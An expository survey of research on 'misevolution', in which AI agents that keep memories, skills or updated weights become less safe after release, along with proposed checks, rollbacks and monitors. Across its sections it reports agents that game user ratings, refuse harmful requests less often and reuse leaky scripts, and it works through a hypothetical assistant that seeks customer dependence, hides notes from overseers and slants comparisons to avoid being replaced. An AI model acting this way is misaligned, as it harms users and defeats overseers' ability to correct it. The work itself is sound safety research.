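In experiments so far, agents that keep what they learn tend to become more useful but also more likely to do harm than they were at release, often without anyone trying to corrupt them. Researchers know the direction of this effect better than its size, because most of them looked for situations in which experience causes trouble.

### Four routes to misevolution

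Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful change that arises from an agent's own self-improvement, without an attacker. They tested agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

To study changes to the weights, the researchers examined models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model behaved less safely after such training, although the problems contained nothing harmful. Several were base models, which have not gone through post-training, so they had little safety training to lose. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through post-training also became less safe. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions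 and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It was then given 160 requests for malicious code, and it refused 99.4% of them without its memory and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with memory, it neither refused nor fully succeeded. The weights were the same in both tests, so the notes in its context must have made the difference. But this was only one model, and the test did not show whether the content of the notes mattered or only the longer prompt.

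In the test of tools, an agent wrote a program for a harmless job and could reuse it in a second job where carelessness was dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to reach system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second jobs went wrong. The test had no comparison group of agents that wrote a new program for each job, so ordinary careless coding may explain much of this figure. Agents also failed to notice malicious code that the researchers had hidden in copies of popular GitHub projects, and the best model rejected only 7.3% of these copies. That is a serious weakness, but an agent would have it before gaining any experience.

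An automatic method spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for solving coding problems. The winning version made three attempts and then chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the model had not changed. The choosing step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, so it would probably pass over a refusal if another attempt had complied. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time. Real attempts at the same request are not fully independent, but this arithmetic may explain most of the fall.

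### Learning what earns a good rating

Suppose a shop's service agent records what it did for each customer and how the customer rated it. Customers who received refunds gave top marks. The next customer only asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent offers a refund. It will probably get another good rating, but the shop has lost money for no reason.

Shao and colleagues use a refund example like this to explain "deployment-time reward hacking", in which an agent finds a shortcut that scores well but defeats the purpose of the score. The agent needs no further training to do this, because it works out from its records what people reward, as it might pick up any other pattern in its context.

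They tested the idea with 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with an invented history of actions and ratings. In over 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the history, none of the models did this. In one medical case, the agent responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories so that repeating past success would be the wrong choice, the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often real records mislead.

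The speed of the change also differed between routes. Shao and colleagues tested two self-training models every ten steps for 200 steps, and the models' safety declined gradually throughout. They also ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated rounds, giving it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

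This contrast is plausible because each training step moves the weights only slightly, while a single record can affect every later request that retrieves it. But the evidence for a sudden collapse comes from one agent and ten test requests, so each request counts for ten percentage points. The researchers also smoothed the self-training curves, which would blur any abrupt drop.

### Unsafe successes saved as skills

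An agent can also learn a harmful procedure from one user and repeat it for another. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings files to an outside address whenever a programmer saves changes, and to keep it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone innocently asks for the standard scripts for a fresh copy of the project, and the agent follows its saved skill and leaks the files.

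The study used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related but harmless ones, and the last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any change in behaviour had to come from the library.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills. Nineteen retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. In 12 of those 15, the agent also completed more of the harmless new tasks than an agent without learned skills, so a company that watched only productivity would have seen an improvement.

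On average, 13.1% of the tasks in the new session led to harm. This fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones in the training sequence, so most of the harm came from bad examples rather than from learning itself. An attacker wrote half of the tasks that the agent learned from, so this is not misevolution in the strict sense, which involves no attacker. The researchers also selected task types where trial runs had already shown that this failure could occur, and every agent used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

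A few malicious tasks may be enough to make harmful behaviour more common. In a test on two of the combinations, the rate of harm was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average for harmless training, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

### Separating learning from chance

An agent that misbehaves after learning might have misbehaved anyway, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran each test with two agents, one that had learned from earlier tasks and an otherwise identical one that had not. Its 48 task sequences involve a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each sequence, five ordinary tasks encourage the agent to become more efficient, thorough or consistent, and five later ones test whether it applies the lesson where it shouldn't.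 For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their twins failed none because of how the researchers chose the tests. The researchers started with tests that the twin passed, then used a search program to reword them and look for versions that the learning agent failed and the twin still passed.

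A fairer comparison includes every version that the search tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%), and their twins failed 833 (24.3%), so learning added about eight percentage points to an already high failure rate. Even this comparison is biased against the learning agents, because the search was looking for tests they would fail. Many versions are also rewordings of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,435 separate tests would.

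Das and colleagues did not run the same search on two agents that had learned nothing. Agents vary from run to run, so one would still fail some tests that the other passed, and the number of these tests would show how many of the 316 failures chance could produce. The researchers did use a judge model to link each failure to the agent's earlier learning, but they acknowledge that attributing a failure to one particular note or tool would require another twin that lacked only that item.

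In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) addressed another confounding factor, changes in an agent's work over time. They ran an email assistant on messages from the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. They therefore froze the memory at regular intervals and gave every frozen copy the same requests.

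In two simulated offices, memory systems that searched widely through the past caused more violations as their history grew, eventually on 30% to 50% of the test requests. The rate for a system that favoured recent messages stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. The researchers had picked requests that at least one system had already failed, so these figures overstate the rates in everyday use, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the history mostly left the trend in place, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

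Some of the violations came from summaries. In one case, an assistant had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stored the two figures as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted requests that went wrong only with a memory, but not those that went wrong only without one. Their count shows how memory can cause harm, but not whether it also prevents harm.

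### Longer prompts, invented memories and automated judges

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for prompt length, which the earlier study did not. The agents learned only from harmless web and household tasks, yet the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o's rate was 37% at first, 51% with experience, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the experience. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the experience evidently mattered. The researchers argue that records of completed work encourage an agent to act and seldom show it when to refuse.

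They also read cases in which experience had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. For Claude on household tasks, 39% of these cases arose mainly because the agent had learned to format its commands correctly. It had been harmless earlier because its commands did not work, so it became more dangerous without losing any restraint.

The length of an agent's memory may still matter in other settings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents a saved note that could lead them to expose passwords, then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work to their memory. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform, though the note stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the longer memory distracted the agents from safety instructions and that the routine material made handling passwords seem normal. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations.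 It also used only 20 requests, so GPT-5.4's failure rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on another represent two and six failures.

Invented memories can exaggerate a danger, as in the 40 cases with misleading ratings, but they can also hide one. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience was out of date. The agents succeeded 88% of the time with a hand-written history that included checking the result, but only 46% of the time with their own experience. They had copied the checking step from the hand-written history and seldom performed it on their own. This experiment measured task success, not safety, but a tidy invented history could similarly make an agent look safer than it is.

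Automated judges produced most of these results, and they agree with people fairly well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found about 91% agreement. One of the judges that Mao and colleagues used matched the majority of human reviewers 93.6% of the time, about as often as any two reviewers matched each other. But an error rate of several per cent could matter for a difference as small as SEABENCH's eight points if the judge tends to err in one direction. In the SEABENCH study, Kimi K2.5 did all the judging, reworded the tests, and was one of the three models tested.

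The experiments include several models from 2026, so the problem did not end with those from 2025. Stronger models are not consistently safer. Password exposures increased least with Claude Opus 4.6 and most steeply with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the rating cases, was the most easily misled.

### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues mostly tried simple instructions, such as telling the agent to use its memories only for reference and to decide for itself. Mao and colleagues built a more elaborate system called SafeEvolve. One model reads each new skill, rates its risk and marks unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows those passages. SafeEvolve then favours useful, low-risk skills when the agent searches its library, and retires skills that keep contributing to harm.

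The first three rows of the table come from Shao and colleagues, and the last two from Mao and colleagues. The final column gives the share of lost safety that the remedy recovered.

| Remedy | Behaviour | Before learning | After learning | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For reference only" | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| "For reference only" | Follows ratings against users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
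| Safety reminder when choosing an answer | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| SafeEvolve | Causes harm on harmless new tasks | 1.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 87% |
| SafeEvolve | Carries out malicious requests | 44.0% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 17% |

SafeEvolve was good at removing a harmful procedure from the library, but did little to restore the agent's refusals. These may be separate problems, because a reviewer can find and delete a script that leaks files, but the agent's general readiness to act may come from hundreds of individually harmless notes.

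It also reduced the share of new tasks that agents completed, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%. These rates are based on 150 tasks, so the two versions differ in harm by only two tasks. A version that judged skills only on usefulness lowered harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Much of the safety gain may therefore come from keeping a better skill library, even without checking it for danger.

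Safety training after self-training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. Asking agents to assess outside code before using it worked better, raising one model's rejection rate for the malicious GitHub projects from 7.3% to 69.0%.

Two other groups tried to catch failures as they happened. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from changed instructions or memories but only 55% of the harm from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks each request against the records retrieved for it before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations, but judging by its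 accuracy scores, around half of its alarms were false.

### Experience that made agents safer

An agent that can become reckless by learning from its successes might also become more cautious if its memory includes refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding harmful requests to the agents' experience. When the memory included refusals of those requests, the attack success rate rose much less, even if the memory also contained cases in which the agent had complied. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much.

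A more precise lesson might avoid this. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a system whose safeguards develop along with the agent. The system forbids lessons about getting around a safety block but allows lessons about recovering from an ordinary fault, such as a timeout. When the evidence supports both usefulness and caution, it gives priority to a narrow lesson that preserves both.

Safety also improved in some cases, though not by design. In four of the 21 combinations that Mao and colleagues tested, agents carried out fewer malicious requests with learned skills than without them. The largest drop was from 65.3% to 56.4%, for OpenAI's Codex with the SkillOpt method, and the smallest was a single request out of 225. With so many comparisons, some of these drops could easily be due to chance. In SEABENCH, only the agent that had learned nothing failed on 242 versions of a test. Experience may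 have prevented some of those failures, but only the learning agent failed on more than twice as many other versions.

Ordinary failures may be another neglected source of caution. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that lessons from failed runs gave guidance that successful runs did not. It measured task performance, so whether such lessons also make agents safer is untested.

### Inherent decay or a fault of design

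The best evidence that agents inherently become less safe as they accumulate experience comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents became less safe in every comparison after learning only from harmless work. But the outcome also depends heavily on what an agent stores and retrieves, which is the best evidence that the fault lies in the design. For example, the agent whose memory favoured recent messages did not become less safe as its history grew. It may have stayed safe because it learned less, though, and an agent that retained nothing would be safer still. A fair test therefore has to compare designs that make the agent equally useful.

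Researchers could give copies of one agent the same thousand tasks, mostly ordinary work with a realistic share of harmful requests. The copies would differ in what they store: nothing, unrelated text of the same length, successes only, or successes together with refusals and the reasons for them. Each kind of memory would have two versions, one recording users' immediate ratings and the other a later review of whether the agent had served the user and the business well.

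After 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 tasks, the researchers would freeze each copy and give it new ordinary tasks, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. People who did not know which copy they were judging would check a large sample of the results, and the researchers would count improvements as well as failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,050 test requests per design, whereas some existing tests use 20 or 40. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several models, and with agents that train their own weights.

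If one design was as useful as the successes-only store and no more harmful than the empty store after a thousand tasks, the decline in safety would be a fault of present designs. If every design tested instead became more harmful as it became more useful, at about the same rate, the decline would look inherent, although an untried design could still prove otherwise.

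## Could a system's goals change as it learns?

An agent's behaviour can get worse without any change in its goals. Some agents in the experiments above became more dangerous only because they had learned to format their commands correctly. A goal here means an outcome that a system keeps working towards even when its usual method fails, so a changed goal would affect many situations, including ones that nobody tested.

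Subramani and colleagues argue that learning after release could change a system's goals in three ways. The system may be rewarded for the wrong things in its work, it may revise its values by reasoning about them, and the new values may spread from one copy to others.

Suppose a software company uses many copies of an assistant to handle subscription renewals. The assistant is honest, helpful and obedient at release. All the copies share one memory, and the company judges them by how many customers renew.

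### Lessons from paid work

Before release, a developer can drop training exercises that reward cheating and add ones that teach honesty. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes learning during use as further training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever the customer needs done. By default, nobody selects these lessons for their effect on the model's character. The essay compares this to how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation.

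The renewals assistant might find that customers who hear about the cheaper plan often go on to cancel, and stop mentioning it.

This step has the most evidence of the three. Cursor already retrains its model on customers' sessions, and the agents in Shao and colleagues' tests repeated whatever had earned good ratings. Researchers have also documented emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. A lesson learned from renewals could therefore affect other work. But many jobs do not reward misconduct, and the experiments on learning agents mostly show changed habits. They do not show an agent looking for new ways to reach a new goal.

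### From many values to a few

The AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example in *Value systematization* is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, Ngo's word for keeping one's existing values.

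When an AI combines its values into a new goal, the result can be good or bad. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to pursue what people would want under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might come to pursue influence over people.

Suppose a customer asks a company's renewals assistant whether a cheaper rival would suit her better. The honest answer is yes, but the company wants her to stay. The assistant reasons that it can help only customers who stay, and concludes that being helpful and winning renewals are both ways of keeping customers reliant on it. Keeping customers reliant is a broader value, and it also applies to questions that the two original values left open, such as whether the company should replace the assistant with another model. If the assistant has lasting memory, it can save this conclusion and start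 from it next time.

The essay by Subramani and colleagues lists four triggers for such reflection. One is a conflict between values, and another is a situation in which people's preferences are unclear. The third is a deliberate request from developers. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium", endorsing its values after careful thought. The last is a discovery that changes the concepts behind a value. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare while being indifferent to other people's.

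There is little evidence that AI systems will do this. When Ngo wrote, he knew of no AI that had systematised even its beliefs in this high-level way. The closest case was grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly generalises much better after further training. He also expects AIs to systematise less than people do, because large networks have more capacity and data than brains and so have less need to simplify. Even people systematise mainly their morality, and seldom their taste in food.

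Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization. A system that values resources in general, then trains in an environment where money is the only resource, may end up valuing only money. The renewals assistant might similarly develop only a fixed habit of pushing annual contracts. That would be bad for customers, but much less dangerous than a broad aim of making them dependent.

### Would a system question its own goals?

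Seth Herd, who also worked on the sequence, expects capable agents to reason about their goals without being told to. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he imagines an agent assembling product reviews. After each subtask, it works out what the subtask was for, which leads it back to the user's request. It could stop there or go on to reason about why it follows that request.

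Herd thinks that some agents will ask what their real goals are, because only a kind of label distinguishes the user's request from the agent's own subgoals. The agent's real top-level goals are implicit in its weights, and nobody has a clear account of them. An agent trained to clear up uncertainty about its task may therefore try to work out what these goals are. It might reasonably conclude that its goal is to follow instructions. But it might also consider situations far outside its training, such as running the world, and conclude that being harmless means forcing people to be safe.

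The main objection is that an agent can reflect on means without questioning ends. An engineer can ask whether a test is worth running without asking why she builds bridges. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that kept questioning the task would waste effort, so ordinary training should discourage such questioning. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another essay in the sequence, takes this objection seriously and also accepts that good initial training might leave an agent's goals largely unchanged even if the agent does reflect on them.

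Herd finds it implausible that an agent would never reason beyond the user's request. If it did so once in a million tasks, ten million tasks would produce about ten cases, and lasting memory could preserve the agent's conclusions. However, those cases would matter only if the conclusions were harmful and the agent acted on them.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested his concern directly. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and others, which examined whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from subgoals back to the goals above them. Herd also reports that in one of his sessions, Claude Opus 4.1 spontaneously suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This anecdote does not show that a model would do so during real work.

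### Values that spread between copies

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values are especially likely to spread through memory shared between copies of an AI. A copy that cares about long-term influence, unlike one that cares only about its current task, has a reason to influence later copies, because those with the same value can help it gain that influence. Mallen adds that many such values are dangerous.

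In his own example, an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare, and leaves notes about this in a memory that people can't read. Later copies read the notes and care more about the issue, until they care enough to want to take power over the developer.

The renewals assistant could follow a similar path. Its copies pool useful lessons in a shared memory, and the copy that concluded it should keep customers reliant on it saves that conclusion there. Other copies adopt it and add advice on making customers dependent. When the company asks them to compare the assistant with a rival model, they slant the comparison, because a replacement would end their influence. A bad incentive, one copy's reasoning and the shared memory have given the assistant a goal that no one at the company chose.

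Whether a value spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to. Call this number $R$. If $k$ later sessions read a note and a share $q$ of them write another like it, then

$$R = kq$$

Suppose 50 sessions read each note. If 1% of them write another, $R = 0.5$, and a note leads to one further note on average before the chain dies out. If 3% do, $R = 1.5$, and the tenth round produces about 58 new notes for each original one. In these terms, Mallen claims that influence-seeking values have a higher $q$ than other values, but nobody has measured $q$.

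Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative" because there are no clear examples. In the nearest case, chatbot personas persuaded users to share "seed prompts" that other people could use to bring up the same persona, but people did the copying. The skill libraries that Mao and colleagues tested carried harmful procedures into new sessions without a person passing them on, but the agents were saving what had worked and were not trying to influence their successors.

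A commenter on Mallen's post argues that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than selection in reinforcement learning, so if training did not produce power-seeking values, deployment probably won't either. The commenter grants that this argument is weaker if the developer works hard to prevent such values during training but does nothing afterwards. That exception could matter, since Mallen knew of no leading AI company that had mentioned addressing such risks.

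### Learning beyond human data

Steven Byrnes gives a different reason to expect goals to change. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. He thinks today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation, from which they also pick up fairly decent human behaviour. A search for results has no such restraint by default, so "it's bad to lie" can turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

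Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years to find entirely new sciences. No human data would have entered the box, so some process inside it must have selected which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects that errors would compound if the models kept whatever seemed right, so he thinks the selection would have to depend on results. As the models learned more from this selection, the influence of their original training on human text would be "diluted away".

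Byrnes believes that language models as we know them could not do this, so his argument concerns future systems that can. The argument also applies more to a language model than to AERA, whose designers write its drives into a part that learning does not alter.

The idea of dilution is the weak point because it suggests that the influence of training depends on its share of the total. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, yet it has a large effect on how a model behaves. A small amount of later training on results might therefore change a model's motives quickly, or a small amount of continued character training might preserve them.

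A commenter on the essay also objects that people learn by pursuing results without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. An AI that had learned something like those instincts from human text might use them to guide its later learning. Byrnes agrees that social instincts restrain people, but says that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI that learns from results. They disagree about whether motives learned by imitation can still restrain an AI once it has gone far beyond the people it imitated.

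### Reasons to expect goals to hold

Character training is the part of post-training that gives a model stable traits such as honesty. The essay on safety and alignment expresses cautious optimism that this training will improve enough to make those traits hard to override, even as a model's weights keep changing. Developers could also repeat a little of the training every day before the model returns to work. For the renewals assistant, this might mean practising cases in which being honest means losing a sale.

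A model's existing values can also affect what it learns. An honest assistant that loses a customer to a better product may conclude that it gave good advice, and become more committed to honesty. Byrnes replies that character training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are, and that a model that has moved far from that writing may lose the connection between promising honesty and being honest. This is a serious concern for the models in his box, but much less so for an assistant that has spent six months working on renewals.

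Readable memory would make many changes visible. If the assistant saved "keep customers reliant on us" as text, a reviewer or a monitoring model could find the note and delete it before other copies acted on it. But there may be too much text for people to read, and a harmless-looking note may mean something different to the agent. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without stealing its own weights.

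Continued learning could also improve alignment. If the assistant misled a customer, the company could correct every copy that day, without waiting for the next model. Correcting the assistant through learning might work better than the usual fix of adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). But methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well.

Models with a full memory might also explain themselves better. Software often removes a model's earlier reasoning from its context, so the model may lack the information to explain what it did. An assistant with a full memory could say why it had left out the cheaper plan, provided it was still honest. Subramani and colleagues also expect that some schemes in which one model monitors another will work less well on agents that keep learning.

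### How the surveyed researchers disagreed

*Perspectives on continual learning* reports the answers of nine respondents, including Mallen, a METR staff member and two doctoral students. Eight of the nine expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. But only three of the seven who answered the next question expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents. These are the first agents able to do most of the world's jobs, or work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Many respondents therefore seem to agree with Herd that agents will reflect on their goals, but don't expect those goals to change much as a result.

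One respondent thought reflection would come mainly from conflicts between an agent's tendencies and from unfamiliar situations, so an agent with a single unified goal would have less reason to reflect. One said the spread of values was already relevant to agents that do not learn continually, and another did not consider it very distinct from the other mechanisms. A third compared predicting such agents' motivations to predicting human cultural evolution. Respondents said the benefits included easier correction of small faults and the chance to steer a model by putting examples of good and bad behaviour in its memory.

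The survey shows that informed people disagree, but not how common each view is. Three out of seven answered "yes", and one more would have made a majority. The respondents had also read excerpts from a draft of the sequence, and Mallen was asked partly about his own argument. The survey's organisers describe it as "fairly low-effort".

### What would count as evidence

Several of these claims can be tested with present models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests training a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then putting it where the goals conflict and recording how it resolves the conflict. Researchers could also ask a model to revise a list of principles, give the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeat this until a copy makes no further changes. They could study the effect of discoveries by training a model on invented documents about a new animal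 on the Pitcairn Islands and checking whether it shows the same concern for that animal as for others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work changes goals | An assistant trained on renewals also misleads people in unrelated jobs, and finds new ways to keep customers when the old ones fail | After months of such work, it behaves like an unused copy in every other job |
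| Reflection makes values simpler and broader | Models with conflicting values repeatedly settle on one broader value and apply it to new cases | They keep weighing the values case by case, or their values become narrower |
| Agents question their top-level goals | Records of ordinary long tasks show agents questioning the user's request, then changing how they act in later sessions | Over millions of tasks, they question only the means, or their conclusions have no later effect |
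| Influence-seeking values spread through memory | Notes expressing such values lead to more new notes than equally useful neutral ones, with $R$ above 1 | These notes spread no more than neutral ones and soon die out |
| Learning beyond human data weakens human-like motives | Models deceive more as they learn from results, despite regular character training | A small, fixed share of character training keeps them honest as they go far beyond what people have taught them |

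## Limiting, checking and undoing what a system learns

Developers don't have to wait for those experiments to decide how much a system may change after release. Three design choices largely determine how well people can govern its growth.

*Bounded or unbounded updates.* Bounded updates keep a system close to the version that was tested. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent with a strongly bounded part. The language model stays fixed, and the only trainable numbers are the odds of choosing each strategy on a short written list. If the list has eight strategies, testers can try all eight before release, and changing the odds cannot add a ninth. Other parts of the agent's software can change more freely and need their own checks. Ordinary training after release is unbounded because it can change any weight by any amount.

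*Legible or opaque updates.* People can read a line in a memory file, but not a change to millions of weights. The weight edits that Fan and colleagues studied fall in between. Each is a short program that an engineer can read and reverse. The engineer can see exactly which settings it changes, but can't tell from it how the edited model will respond to a dangerous request.

If each copy of a system serves one customer and keeps its own notes, a bad lesson affects only that customer. A shared memory spreads the lesson to every copy, but a single deletion also removes it for all of them, provided no copy has acted on it or written further notes based on it.

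### An update check, step by step

Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices wants to stop asking for confirmation when a known supplier bills less than £500. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a procedure the company could follow:

1. **Propose.** The agent writes the new rule, and the company freezes the wording.
2. **Set the standard.** Before any test, the company decides what it requires. For example, the agent must complete at least five percentage points more invoices without help, and its accuracy at spotting fraud may fall by at most one point.
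3. **Check the fixed limits.** No gain in speed can make up for breaking a spending limit or an access rule.
4. **Test.** The old and new versions handle the same invoices, which played no part in writing the rule.
5. **Accept or reject.** If the rule passes, the company first tries it on a small share of real invoices.
6. **Record.** The company saves the new version, the evidence for it, and the old version in case it needs to go back.

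The agent must not be able to influence the check. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not change the security tests or expand its own permissions. The check should also be stricter for changes with wider effects. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent could save a fact about one project after a light check, while a new tool might need tests on unseen tasks and a working way to undo the change. For agents that control robots, *ETA* (2026) bans some updates. For instance, an agent may not save the coordinates of objects, because they would mislead it as soon as someone moved the objects.

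Lonkar compares the updated agent's fraud detection with that of a fixed reference version, not the version just before the update. Otherwise, twenty updates that each made detection one point worse could all pass, leaving the agent twenty points worse.

Strong guarantees need a lot of tests. Suppose each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on every invoice. If the new version scores higher by $\bar d$ on average over $n$ invoices, and the company accepts a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, then the true difference is at least

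$$\bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result that Lonkar builds on. If the two versions score equally well and $\delta$ is 5%, the company needs about 60,000 invoices to rule out a loss of more than one point, and about 2,400 to rule out a loss of more than five. Other statistical methods can work with fewer invoices when the two versions seldom differ.

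An automated judge adds another source of error, because an update may raise the judge's scores just by changing the agent's style. Lonkar's method therefore uses a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, to score a separate sample for each proposed change. He has tested the method only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

### What a rollback leaves behind

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing an agent's skills in a version-control system, as programmers do with code, so that people can quickly restore any earlier state. Deleting the visible file may not be enough, because, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out, a rollback must also restore search indexes and any settings the agent derived from the deleted material. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a defence that stops an agent from retrieving a bad skill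 again but doesn't repair the skills already built on it. The survey also recommends repeating the before-and-after tests when the agent is updated again and comparing the results with the original baseline, to catch slow drift.

A rollback cannot recover money the invoice agent has already paid to a fraudster or recall an email it has sent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends limiting spending and requiring authorisation for consequential actions. A daily payment limit would cap the invoice agent's losses from a bad rule even if nobody noticed the rule until evening.

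### Small risks add up

If each update has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a harmful change that the check misses, the chance of at least one such change after a thousand updates is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

An agent that updates itself ten times a day makes a thousand updates in 100 days. To keep the chance of accepting a harmful change below 1% over that period, the check could let one through in only about 1 of every 100,000 updates. In practice, the errors may not be independent. If a check misses an average of one harmful change per thousand updates, a blind spot could let several into one agent and none into another. This would lower the chance that any given agent accepts a harmful change, but the average would stay the same.

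Sengupta proposes giving all of an agent's edits a single error budget. Say the budget is 5%. One way to divide it is to allow edit number $k$ an error chance of

$$\delta_k = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many edits the agent makes, even if the errors are not independent. By the Hoeffding formula, the number of tests grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the thousandth edit needs only about five times as many tests as the first.

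This check is a good way to avoid being misled by chance about something the tests measure, but it doesn't help with harms that no test measures. Sengupta left it out of the agent's live coding runs because it took too long, so those runs are no evidence that it works in practice.

### Harmless changes that fail together

Even a perfect check of each update on its own can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose an agent's instructions let members of a group use any bank account the agent has on file. One update adds Bob to the group when there are no accounts on file, and another saves an account's details. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the money.

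Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* and tested for such failures. They paired updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools. Each update was safe and useful alone, and no attacker was involved. Forty-three pairs caused a safety violation, with rates ranging from 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark to 19 of 1,243 on another. They also found 18 sets of three updates that failed although every pair within them was safe. All tests used one model, Qwen3-32B.

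Testing every combination soon becomes unworkable. If an agent's memory, instructions and tools each contain 100 items, there are 1.03 million ways to combine one item from each of two or all three, and adding one item creates another 10,200. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks only the combinations an agent is using, just before it acts. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark and checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions.

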